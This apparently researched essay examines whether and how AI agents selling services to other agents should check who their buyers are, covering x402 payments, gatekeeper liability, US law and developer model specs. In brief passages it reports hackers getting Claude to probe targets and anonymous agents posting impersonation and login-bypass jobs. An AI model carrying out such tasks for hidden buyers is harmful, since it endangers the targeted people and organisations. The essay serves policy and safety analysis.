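# Know-your-customer checks by AI agents that sell services to other agents

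## Agents that sell to agents, and the customer checks that already exist

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools, read the result and repeat until the task is done. Some agents now buy what they need over the web, such as a dataset, an hour of computing or a piece of analysis, and the seller may also have left the whole transaction to an agent.

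Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to establish who a customer is, who controls it and what business it does. Banks must carry them out by law, and exporters of sensitive goods and makers of synthetic DNA have related checks. Trade between agents has mostly developed without any. The lack of checks matters little for a weather forecast but more for a product that could help someone do damage, because a harmful customer can have software buy it without appearing in the transaction.

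A small security company might sell website scans through an agent for fifty cents each. The agent accepts a web address, probes the site for weaknesses such as out-of-date software or an exposed administrator login, and returns a ranked list of what it found. The same report could help the site's owner fix the weaknesses or help an intruder break in.

### How one agent buys from another

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides such a purchase into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Groups of companies have written standards that cover parts of this process, and Hodge (2026) lists four in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs. Google's AP2 lets a merchant verify that a user authorised an agent's purchases. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that users can buy things during a conversation. MPP, from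 Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines. The fourth, x402, is the most widely adopted and the only one whose full volume is visible on public ledgers.

The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago and that hardly anyone used. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed the standard and has since given it away. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body with forty members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, had taken it over. Payment is nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that holds the value of a dollar. With Coinbase's *How it works* as a guide, the sale of one scan runs like this:

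1. The buying agent sends an ordinary web request for a scan of a particular site.
2. The seller's server answers with the 402 code and a machine-readable price notice: fifty cents, the means of payment it accepts, and the address of the wallet that should receive the money.
3. The buying agent signs a payment with the private key of its own wallet and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
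4. The server forwards the payment to a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and puts them through on the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator reports whether the payment is good.
5. The selling agent runs the scan.
6. The facilitator settles the payment, which moves fifty cents from one wallet to the other.
7. The server sends the report to the buying agent, along with a confirmation of payment.

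Settlement takes about a second, according to Coinbase, and under the usual pricing schemes nobody can reverse it. The seller does the work after verification but before any money moves, so a careful seller can still turn a customer away at the fourth step without owing a refund.

Yet the seller never learns who the customer is. The x402 specification lists what the signed authorisation contains: the payer's wallet address, the recipient's, the amount, the times between which the authorisation is valid, a random number that prevents reuse, and the signature. The facilitator then makes six checks, all on the payment: that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the time window is open, that the terms match the seller's notice, and that a simulated transfer succeeds. Coinbase's *Client / Server Flow* presents the lack of identification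 as a convenience, since sellers need not manage client identities and buyers need no account beyond a wallet. *The next era of payments*, from the consultancy KPMG, advertises "No KYC, no login, no credit card; the wallet is the identity."

Coinbase runs a facilitator that checks the payer's and recipient's addresses against US sanctions lists and risk signals from blockchain tracing, and declines payments that fail. Because it checks only addresses, a new wallet with money from an ordinary source can pass, whoever holds the key. Not every sale goes through this facilitator. Coinbase's *x402*, the standard's public code repository, names permissionless use as a design goal, so anyone may run a facilitator, and a seller may verify and settle payments without one. Coinbase's *FAQ* predicted that some enterprises would set up private facilitators with their own KYC procedures. An optional x402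 extension lets a buyer prove that it controls a particular wallet, so a seller can recognise a returning key but not identify its holder. Credentials that tie an agent to a named operator are a separate layer, and the basic payment works without them.

### How much of this trade is real

Between May 2025 and September 2026, known facilitators settled about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 transactions on three blockchains, or about 26 cents per payment, according to Hodge. Much of this was not commerce. After Hodge excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, $25.62 million remained, about half the total.

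The agents' share of the remainder is harder to measure, because a scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records on the ledger. Hodge therefore used a loose test and a strict one. The loose test counted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test counted only the payers that sustained this pattern for months and had also either registered in a public directory of agents or bought from more than one seller. The share that looked agentic was 0.6% under the strict test and 7.5% under the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over the whole period.

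Both tests may miss real agents. They assume that an agent shops around and so pays different prices, but Hodge concedes that many agents today may have a single purpose and pay one service repeatedly. An agent that bought the same fifty-cent scan every night would fail even the loose test. The screen for sellers with few buyers would also exclude a new scanning business and all its customers. The loose test also wrongly passes a script whose payments happen to vary.

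TRM Labs sells blockchain analysis, and Hodge's article ends by predicting a need for automated compliance, which is close to what the company offers. But the finding that most of the traffic is hollow does not obviously benefit TRM, and university researchers who measured the same system reached a similar view. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 settlement they could identify on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase launched, over 280 days to June 2026. They found 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million.

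They checked whether money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own circle. They grouped wallets that had received their starting funds from the same source into clusters, then followed the payments. About 21% of settlements were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked cluster. Three wallets alone paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Generating such traffic costs almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the network fees, and it raises a service's position in public rankings based on transaction count.

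Ling and colleagues put genuine trade between independent parties somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount they could show had reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure, 46% of the value on Base, is the amount they could not show to be manufactured. Hodge's cruder screens left 49% across three blockchains, so the two studies roughly agree on how much to discard. Ling and colleagues did not estimate the agents' share, and their range is far too wide to settle it.

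*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, had found more than 138 million payments on Base. Ling and colleagues could place only 15% of a similar total outside a linked cluster, so readers can infer little about customers from the payment count alone.

Sellers still need to know their customers when the sums are small, because a fifty-cent report can expose a site worth millions, but small sums make checking harder. Hodge points out that agent payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed around human spending fail on both measures. A business that charges fifty cents also can't afford a two-dollar check unless it can spread the cost over many orders.

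### Who stands behind an order

In the scan business, the *seller* is the security company, which deploys the *selling agent* and keeps the money. The *buying agent* places the order and pays. Its *operator* is the person or company that runs it, such as a firm that maintains websites for small hotels. The operator acts for a *principal*, here one of the hotels. The *ultimate beneficiary* is whoever ends up owning, controlling or using the purchase, no matter how many intermediaries are involved. That could be the hotel, an insurer that wanted to see a scan before renewing a policy, or someone the hotel has never heard of.

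One person often fills several of these roles. A hotelier who runs an agent on a laptop and fixes the site is operator, principal and beneficiary at once. Other arrangements can involve more parties. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes layered delegation, in which an institution hands a task to an agent that relies on a wallet company, an outside data provider or another agent. Hodge found that payments for AI services were flowing through an agent-payment router in mid-2026, which puts one more party between the seller and whoever wanted the service.

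The seller sees a wallet at the near end of this chain, and even the full ledger may not help it trace much further. Ling and colleagues had every transaction to work with and still could not tell who controlled a given wallet. Their best clue was shared funding, which is ambiguous because companies that provide wallets for many customers' agents fund them all from a single treasury. Unrelated hotels that use the same provider can therefore look like one operator with many wallets.

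Even a seller that could see the whole chain would have to decide what to check. "Who benefits?" can mean who owns or controls the buyer, or who will use the result, and a buyer can pass one check and fail the other. A company with a concealed owner might order a scan of its own shop and fix every problem on the list. A consultancy whose documents are all in order might order a scan of a hospital's site, and one of its staff might pass the report to extortionists. A seller that checked only ownership would refuse the first order and accept the second.

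### Three older kinds of check

Banks use KYC checks mainly to find out who owns or controls a customer. Before opening an account, a bank establishes the customer's identity from documents or reliable records and learns what the account is for. It then keeps watching for activity that does not fit. When the customer is a company, the bank must also look for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In many countries the usual threshold is a 25% stake, but anyone who exercises control by other means also counts. This is meant to stop people from hiding behind companies that exist only on paper. These checks depend on the customer needing an account. In conventional finance, as Gong notes, a software agent cannot act as a counterparty until somebody has gone through onboarding and KYC screening. On open blockchains, an agent needs only a wallet to transact.

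The end-use check comes from export control and covers what happens to a product after the sale. An exporter of a high-precision machine tool, for example, has to consider what the tool will do, who will operate it and where it will end up, because a sale that is lawful when the tool goes to a car-parts factory may be unlawful when it goes to a missile programme. The company that pays may be a distributor, so knowing its identity is not enough. Exporters look for inconsistencies in the customer's account and may ask for a written statement of the intended use, but that statement can be false, and the product can change hands later.

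Dual-use screening examines each order for signs that it could be dangerous. DNA manufacturers, for example, compare requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In trade law, "dual-use" describes items with both civilian and military applications. More loosely, it describes services, such as the website scan, that have ordinary uses but could also contribute to serious harm. Because most orders raise no concern, a supplier can limit its questions about ownership and use to the few that do. But screening can't help the security company distinguish the hotelier from the intruder, because their orders for the same site are identical.

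### Shared rules and open settings

How much a seller can borrow from these practices depends on where it meets its customers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, and trust is based on knowing where they came from. Under federated governance, trust is based on a framework that several organisations share, either by mutual agreement or on the terms of a mediating party such as a marketplace. In open environments, no central body governs, counterparties distrust each other by default, and any trust has to come from verification.

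A marketplace could require every operator to identify itself on joining and to answer for its agents' orders. The security company selling scans could then rely on that check instead of making its own. On the open web, the company has only what the buying agent presents, and a shared catalogue does not change that. Coinbase runs a catalogue for x402 services, the Bazaar, which has no registration form. Services get listed through a successful paid call, and Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement."

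A business can also end up in the open setting without choosing to. Reid and colleagues warn that a company that built its system for human customers will be dealing with an agent it does not govern as soon as one of those customers sends an agent instead. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, they found that consumers' agents were already starting to appear as users of customer-facing services, while companies' own outward-facing agents were mostly limited to narrow, tightly controlled tasks.

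Reid and colleagues' framework does not cover failures in which a human principal breaks rules it had agreed to. This gap matters for the security company because, even if a marketplace requires every operator to name its principal and state the purpose of each order, the customer with the most to hide is the most likely to lie.

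## Whether a seller should check who it is serving

If the customers with the most to hide can lie, a seller needs a good reason to go to the trouble of checking them. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Some services can contribute to serious harm.
2. The order alone often does not reveal the harm.
3. The seller can learn more at modest cost.
4. Nobody else in the chain may be in a position to find out.

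If all four premises hold for a service, and people ought to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice, then the seller should check its customer before supplying it. The argument does not apply to services for which any premise is false, such as weather forecasts.

Legal scholars have made much the same argument about other trades. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) uses the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation explains why states rely on them. In the standard economic model, an offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A $100,000 fine with a 1% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $1,000, which would not deter someone who stood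 to make $5,000. Raising the fine doesn't help if the offender couldn't pay it, and better detection costs the state money. A gatekeeper that already deals with the offender may notice the misconduct sooner than the state would and stop it at a lower cost.

### How well the premises hold

The potential for harm is the easiest premise to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude model against thirty targets around the world and succeeded against a few. They got Claude to test the targets' systems for weaknesses, as honest security companies also do.

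An order often reveals little about the buyer's intent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that requests can look harmless one at a time but be harmful together. A complete order can be just as uninformative, since a hotelier and an intruder may ask for the same scan.

The premise about the burden of checks is weaker. The security company could ask a buying agent for evidence that the site's owner has agreed to the scan. A hotelier could provide it once and then order a scan every night, while an intruder would have to fake it. Other facts, such as who will eventually read a report, are much harder to establish, and a seller that asks may learn only what the customer wants it to believe.

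In some sales, another party has already checked the customer. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that banks and services with user accounts already authenticate their customers, but that no comparable system existed for dealings between agents. Credentials for agents have since appeared, but they remain optional. If a marketplace has already identified the operator, a second check by the seller may add little. Whether the law requires the marketplace or the seller to make the check is a separate question.

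### Evidence from a market where software hires people

Some of the closest evidence on what anonymous software buyers ask for comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for jobs in the physical world. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 job listings, or "bounties", that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software submitted 99 of them (32.7%) directly, using either an access key or MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The rest came through the website.

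The 32.7% figure does not measure the share of listings that AI agents posted, because a person can submit listings with a script and an agent can use a website through a browser. Some accounts do look automated. One posted twenty listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another's listings directed results to an address that would work only for software running on the poster's own machine.

Two coders read all 303 listings without seeing each other's labels and marked each one as relevant to security or not. They disagreed on 24, talked those through, and counted a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the relevant listings into six classes of abuse:

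- reconnaissance and verification, meaning the gathering of information about places or people (12 listings)
- fraudulent accounts and credentials (8)
- manipulation of social media (5)
- fraud involving referral bonuses (5)
- impersonation, such as sitting job interviews under someone else's professional profile (4)
- help with getting past login codes (1)

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 listings, but a later test of screening rules counts 51 cases of abuse, so between 12% and 17% of listings looked abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar also report a kappa of 0.86 for the first round of coding. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. With 24 disagreements among 303 listings, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.84, and if the coders marked between 12% and 17% of listings as abuse, it would have been roughly 0.6 to 0.7. That is still fairly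 good agreement, but it shows only that the coders read the listings similarly.

The two coders may have agreed on labels that were wrong. Their reconnaissance class includes photographs of a glacier and phone calls to a public library to confirm its opening hours. Both also marked as security-relevant a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a Barcelona venue. These jobs might have served a hidden scheme, or they might have been ordinary errands. Two researchers who were looking for abuse could not tell which from the text, which supports the premise that orders often reveal little.

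Like a selling agent, workers on RentAHuman see the task but not its purpose. They also cannot tell whether software is hiring them, because the platform's data described the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. The study shows that some buyers will use an open market for jobs that look abusive, and that whoever does the job may have no way to know what it is for.

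The sample cannot show how often selling agents receive such orders. Many of the listings sought things that only a person can supply, such as a verified identity or a presence at a particular address, and a worker may refuse a job that software would carry out. The sample also covers the first two weeks of a new site, RentAHuman, with more than half of the listings from launch week, and workers had filled almost none of the openings. The site has since grown, from 539,000 registered workers reported in February to more than 787,000 profiles advertised in December 2026.

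### Innocent helpers

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets someone unwitting to carry out a criminal act is guilty of the crime, and the unwitting helper is not. Krook illustrates this with the English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder although he had not given the child the apple himself. His wife, who did not know about the poison, was not convicted.

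The doctrine shifts responsibility to whoever set the crime in motion. Krook argues that this may not work when an AI agent makes the arrangements. The agent might divide a crime among several hired people, none of whom knows enough to be guilty. The agent is not a legal person. Its user may never have intended a crime, or may be hiding behind a shell company, and its developer can often say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

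Krook tests this on five imagined scenarios, considering whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would be liable in each, mainly under English law. Only one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

The gap is smaller than the tally suggests. Five of the nine "no" answers are for the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any of the scenarios, and a count of invented cases does not show how often real ones would occur. But Krook's scenario with an unknown user closely resembles anonymous trade between agents. In such a case, the hired helper may be the only human the police can identify, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold the helper responsible.

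A selling agent is software, so it cannot be an innocent agent in the legal sense. The seller is closer to the helper's position, though it may never have seen the order, and its ignorance might not fully protect it. Krook notes that a helper who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance, and he thinks courts may come to expect reasonable care from anyone who takes work from an AI agent. Sellers therefore have their own reason to check who they are serving. A record of who placed the order would also give investigators a lead when the payment trail stops at a wallet.

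### Objections to checking

Most purchases are harmless, and people routinely buy things like newspapers without identifying themselves. A journalist whose agent buys company records may have good reason to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity can endanger people, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas, and accept that tying agents to legal identities will not suit every use.

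This is a strong argument against checking everyone, but the four premises do not require that. It is weaker for the few services that could do serious damage, especially if a trusted intermediary holds the customer's name and releases it only for good cause, as Chan and colleagues suggest. American courts and legislatures have taken a similar middle course with the internet, according to *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. They worried about collateral damage to innocent activity but were unwilling to leave plainly damaging activity alone when they could curb it.

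A determined offender can also evade a check by finding a seller that does not ask, or by using a front customer, a real and verifiable person or company that buys for someone who stays hidden. People evade controls even when much less is at stake. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reported that eBay and other online businesses were trying to block AI agents and that some users were finding workarounds. Huang adds that evasion can lead all gatekeepers to spend more on checks than the checks are worth to society, because when one tightens its checks, wrongdoers move to its competitors, which tighten theirs in response.

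A check can still be useful if some offenders evade it. Opportunists may not bother to recruit a front, and a front is one more person investigators can question. The value of a refusal depends largely on what else the offender could do. Free software can run a basic website scan, so an intruder whom the security company turned away might lose only a few minutes. If only a handful of sellers offered a service and all of them checked, an offender would find it much harder to go elsewhere.

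Honest customers bear part of the burden. In Huang's example, the threat of money-laundering penalties has led banks to drop customers who look risky and to withdraw from Caribbean countries. People who already struggled to get an account then find it even harder, and the poverty that can follow costs the banks nothing. Huang also cites Hamdani's argument that gatekeepers who cannot tell good customers from bad may raise prices for everyone to cover their liability, which drives the good ones away. An operator with a new wallet and no trading history could easily be refused service or priced out.

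Sellers can limit this burden by asking questions only where the stakes justify them and by letting customers answer before refusing to serve them. Sellers cannot eliminate it, so the case for any particular check also depends on its error rate and cost.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a seller is poorly equipped to investigate its customers, since it has no power to demand documents and may have no training in what to look for. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) points out that gatekeepers depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch, and may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. Tuch thinks it is very hard to show that making gatekeepers liable deters wrongdoing more cheaply than pursuing the wrongdoers and their companies directly. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed duty would give private firms broad,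 unaccountable authority.

Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, shows that American law already requires large companies to do this kind of work by policing third parties in areas such as environmental protection, employment and consumer protection. Unlike those companies, a small scanning business cannot afford a compliance department.

A better reply is that the duty can be narrow. A seller can ask a question and decline the order if the answer makes no sense, without having to prove that a crime is under way. It can leave investigation to someone with the power to do it. Tuch examines a similar proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, in which gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator and receive immunity in return. He supports it but finds the immunity hard to get right, because reporting is just another burden if the immunity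 is too narrow, and a gatekeeper has little reason to keep looking after it files a report if the immunity is too broad.

### Judging only the order, or tracing the customer later

A seller could ignore the customer's identity and judge only the service requested. This takes few resources, requires no personal data and treats every customer alike. It also catches careless offenders. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the 303 listings, looking for such things as requests to create accounts or move the conversation to a private messaging service. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the coders had marked as abuse.

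The rules would probably perform worse in practice. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the listings, tested them on the same listings, and confirmed two borderline cases as abuse only after the rules had flagged them. They also concede that a more sophisticated poster could get past the rules by rewording a request. Better software might recognise the rewording, but it could not distinguish between two customers who send the same order by reading the order alone. A seller could look for a pattern across several orders, but it would need to recognise returning customers, which is part of the identity problem.

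The other alternative is to sell to anyone and hold the customer responsible if harm follows. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits after the fact work better than safety rules set in advance. He had government rules in mind, but the factors are useful for private checks too:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works well when the parties understand the risks of an activity better than an authority does. A buyer usually knows what it plans to do with a scan, and neither a regulator nor the seller does.
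- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters poorly when the person responsible could not cover the damage. A lone intruder could cause losses far beyond anything a court could recover.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** Liability also deters poorly when victims are unlikely to sue, and they can hardly sue someone they cannot identify.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits arise only when something has gone wrong, whereas a check in advance imposes costs on harmless orders as well.

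For ordinary purchases, the savings in administrative cost are a good reason to wait until harm occurs instead of checking every buyer first. For dangerous services sold to anonymous wallets, the difficulty of finding the culprit and recovering the money probably matters more than those savings, and compensation is a poor substitute for preventing irreversible harm.

Tracing also depends on an identity check. A wallet address seldom leads to a person, so a seller that keeps no other record gives a victim very little to work with. Someone has to link the agent to a person or company before the harm occurs, even if that link stays confidential until a court needs it. Tracing can still spare the seller from judging a customer's intentions.

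The two approaches can support each other. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that rules set in advance fall short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and that liability falls short because some of those who cause harm are never sued or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than relying on one. A seller might similarly make a modest check before the sale and keep enough information for an investigator to follow up later.

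### When the duty is strongest and weakest

Kraakman set three conditions for a good gatekeeper, which Huang summarises as efficacy, cost and incentive. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct, do so for less than the authorities could, and already have its own reason to try. A seller comes closest to meeting these conditions when misuse could cause severe or irreversible harm, few others offer the service, and a simple question would expose many of the customers it should not serve. Its duty to check is stronger if no marketplace or payment company has already asked that question. For example, a seller whose agent finds previously unknown weaknesses in hospital systems would have a strong duty to check.

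The duty to check is weakest when the service is harmless or freely available elsewhere, or when nothing the seller could learn would change its decision. It is also weak when a useful check would require so much information that honest customers would give up.

The fifty-cent scan falls between these extremes. A full identity check would be hard to justify for a report that an intruder could produce with free software, but the security company can reasonably ask for evidence that the site's owner agreed to the scan.

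## Who must do the checking: the model, the seller, the marketplace or the payment service

The security company can decide on its own to ask for the owner's consent. Separately, as of December 2026, US law requires banks and certain other businesses to identify their customers, but lets most sellers of agent services decide whether to do so.

### What the law requires now

The law lists the types of business that must do bank-style KYC. In the United States, these include banks, securities brokers, casinos and companies that transmit money for others. A website scanner is not on the list, and accepting stablecoins for its own work does not generally put it there.

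It is harder to say whether KYC rules cover an x402 facilitator, because that depends on how the facilitator operates. It forwards a payment that the buying agent has already signed, usually without holding the money, and US regulators have given a lot of weight to who controls the funds when deciding who counts as a money transmitter.

US sanctions bind every American citizen, resident and company, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties on a seller that did not know its customer was on a sanctions list. But sanctions law does not specify how sellers must avoid listed customers. The security company must not deal with a listed person, but no rule requires it to collect a name before it sells a fifty-cent report.

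US export controls depend on the product, its destination, who will use it and for what. Many of the restrictions on end use also depend on what the seller knew. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer it if the seller deliberately avoided learning the facts. A seller can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs in an order, but it has no general duty to investigate an order that raises no suspicion.

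Much online work may not count as an export. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, reviews opinions on cloud services from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. In 2009, the bureau concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when its customer uses that power to create controlled technology and downloads the result. In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

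A foreign customer who orders a scan uses the security company's scanner in much this way. A selling agent that wrote controlled technical data and sent it abroad might be in a different position, because the seller would have produced the exported data. Latham & Watkins caution that the opinions depend on their facts and were not meant as a complete set of rules.

No general US law requires an ordinary seller of agent services to identify its customers. The EU's Digital Services Act and the US INFORM Consumers Act require certain online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell on them, but not the buyers.

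### Proposals for cloud providers and a rule for chips

US policymakers have come closest to requiring such checks for computing power. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would make American companies that rent out basic computing resources run a customer identification programme. Before opening an account, a provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If they all are, the remaining requirements would not apply.

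Providers would collect the names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and means of payment of foreign customers and owners, and the IP addresses from which they used the service. A wallet address would count as payment information, but providers would still need the other details. A beneficial owner would be, as is usual, anyone with substantial control or a 25% stake. Providers would have to keep records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used, and make their foreign resellers run similar programmes.

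The proposal would cover only some of what agents buy, because it applies to services on which customers can run software of their own choosing. An hour of computing could qualify, but a website scan would not. The proposal also assumes that a customer has an account, which it defines as a formal business relationship with recorded transactions. A one-off purchase from a wallet might not fit that definition, so a provider could argue that it had no account to check.

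The proposal was still not final in March 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act to address what they called a major loophole, which let China rent advanced chips it was not allowed to buy. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026), but reporting would depend on providers checking for misuse.

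The Remote Access Security Act would go further by allowing the Bureau of Industry and Security to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, including through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in March it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

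Passing the act would not by itself require anyone to check a customer. Latham & Watkins explain that the bureau would first have to write regulations specifying which items needed a licence for remote use, and for whom. Those regulations could cover only advanced chips or a much wider range of technology. The Senate version specifically mentions using controlled items to train AI models capable of offensive cyber operations, which is quite different from selling a scan for out-of-date software.

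One customer-check requirement for remote users is already in force. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the bureau reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if the exporter meets certain conditions. One condition is that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

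The exporter must describe those procedures in its application. It must also list any remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The conditions explicitly cover customers who rent the chips to train or run AI models. The old presumption of refusal applies to an exporter that does not provide the required certification.

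This makes the data centre, which can see who logs in, responsible for the check, although the chip exporter applies for the licence. But the rule affects few transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 additional applications a year. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (September 2026) reported Nvidia's statement that licences granted in May had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China had brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

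### Four places to put the check

Little law settles who must check buyers, so the duty could fall to any of four parties: the AI model behind the selling agent, the seller, the marketplace, or the company that handles the payment or provides the wallet. They differ in what information they can access and how easily a buyer can avoid them.

| Party | What it can see | How it can refuse | Its incentives | How a buyer can avoid it |
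|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The order and whatever else the seller's software passes to it | Decline the task | Depend on training; the developer wants both safe use and paying customers | Find a seller using another model, or one with its safeguards removed |
| Seller | The order, the paying wallet, past sales and answers to its questions | Decline before starting work | Earns a fee from each sale but may share the blame for harm | Go to a seller that does not ask |
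| Marketplace | Accounts and orders across many sellers | Suspend an account | Earns from trade but has a reputation to protect | Buy directly on the open web |
| Facilitator or wallet company | Wallets and payments, and sometimes a verified identity | Block the payment or freeze the wallet | Earns from volume but risks sanctions penalties | Use another facilitator or hold its own keys |

The main advantage of having the model check customers is that a developer who trained it to do so would affect every seller using that model, including sellers that would never have added checks of their own. But the model cannot distinguish a hotel's maintenance firm from an intruder claiming to be one unless the seller's software gives it a customer record.

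A wallet company can spread the cost of an identity check more easily than a seller can, because a customer it has checked once can make thousands of fifty-cent payments without being checked again. A facilitator that sees only the payment cannot do this. Neither is likely to know whether a website's owner agreed to a scan, and telling them would reveal what each customer was buying and why.

A marketplace can identify operators when they open accounts, and it may notice a split order, in which a customer buys parts of a harmful project from several sellers. It loses these advantages if it is only a catalogue with no registration, like Coinbase's Bazaar, or if buyers can buy elsewhere.

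The seller is the only one of the four that takes part in every sale. A sale may involve no marketplace or outside payment service, and the seller may run an ordinary script instead of an AI model. The seller can also ask the buyer questions specific to the service before doing the work. When a service calls for a check, the seller should therefore be responsible for it, even if someone else carries out part of the check.

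A marketplace could confirm the operator's identity while the security company asked for evidence of the site owner's consent. The Department of Commerce proposed a similar arrangement for cloud resellers, which could agree with the original provider to use its identification programme. Unless responsibility is clearly assigned, the seller and the marketplace could each assume that the other had checked the customer.

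The weakness of this arrangement is that the seller, like other gatekeepers, depends on fees from the customers it checks. A marketplace could help by removing sellers that repeatedly skip checks, but on the open web only the law could impose a comparable penalty.

### What developers ask of their models

The published rules for two leading model families mainly cover whose instructions a model should follow. They support checks that a seller chooses to make, but do not require a model to identify customers before serving them.

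OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), its public rules for model behaviour, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

If the security company built its selling agent on an OpenAI model, the company would be the developer. The buying agent's status would depend on how the company set up its software. An order that arrived as a user message would have a user's authority, so the model should normally carry it out. If the same order arrived as a tool result, the model should treat it as information. Either way, the company could instruct the model to refuse any scan without evidence of consent, and nothing the buying agent wrote should override that instruction.

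These ranks depend on the role that the software assigns to a message, and do not establish who sent it. The OpenAI document says that a model used through a developer's application cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. A beneficiary is even harder for the model to detect behind a buying agent, its operator and perhaps another intermediary.

OpenAI replaced this version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

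Two of the changes he describes matter for selling agents. The new version treats manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk, while the earlier version treated it as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal. The new version also tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. A selling agent that is not allowed to scan a site without consent should not hire another agent to do so.

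Mowshowitz also notes that the highest-ranking rules put more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. This could matter if legislators introduced a duty to identify customers.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude classes agents that belong to other parties as "non-principals", meaning that Claude does not act on their behalf. Claude should be courteous to them but need not obey them, and it may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. The constitution also says that Claude usually cannot verify whom it is talking to. It suggests considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them.

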